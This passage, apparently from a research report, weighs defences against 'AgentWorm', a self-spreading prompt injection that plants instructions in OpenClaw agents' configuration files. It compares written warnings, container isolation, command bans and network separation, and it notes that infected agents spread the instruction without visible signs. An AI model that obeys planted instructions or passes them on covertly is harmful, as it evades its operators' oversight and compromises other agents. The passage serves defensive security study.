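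The evidence on written warnings is mixed. In the "mind virus" experiments, a paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas nearly eliminated infections. Against AgentWorm, general advice to be careful reduced the success rate only from 65% to 55%, and explicit rules against changing the configuration file reduced it to 37%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the warning and the planted instruction end up in the same file, and the language model often follows whichever is more specific. In the model above, with 5% cleaning, the drop to 37% relaxes the limit from one contact every 12 cycles to one every 7.

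OpenAI reports a much larger effect, saying that the instructions and surrounding software used in its products can reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym tests more than a hundredfold. But the company measured how readily agents misbehave, not how readily they copy one another.

Isolation produced the strongest result. When Zhang and colleagues confined OpenClaw's tools to a temporary container, AgentWorm failed in every trial because its changes to the configuration file disappeared when the session ended. A ban on running unapproved commands stopped the harmful payload but not the spread, so infected agents kept passing the instruction on without visible signs of infection. The container also discards useful changes that an agent makes to its own files. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers could read had the container turned on.

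Separate containers can still exchange data if they share a network. Wu and colleagues started two containers with the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, and passed fresh data from one to the other over a network they shared. Removing the receiving container's network access blocked the transfer but still let it run programs locally. The agents in the July incident also had separate containers but shared a package server, which OpenAI removed from their environment afterward.
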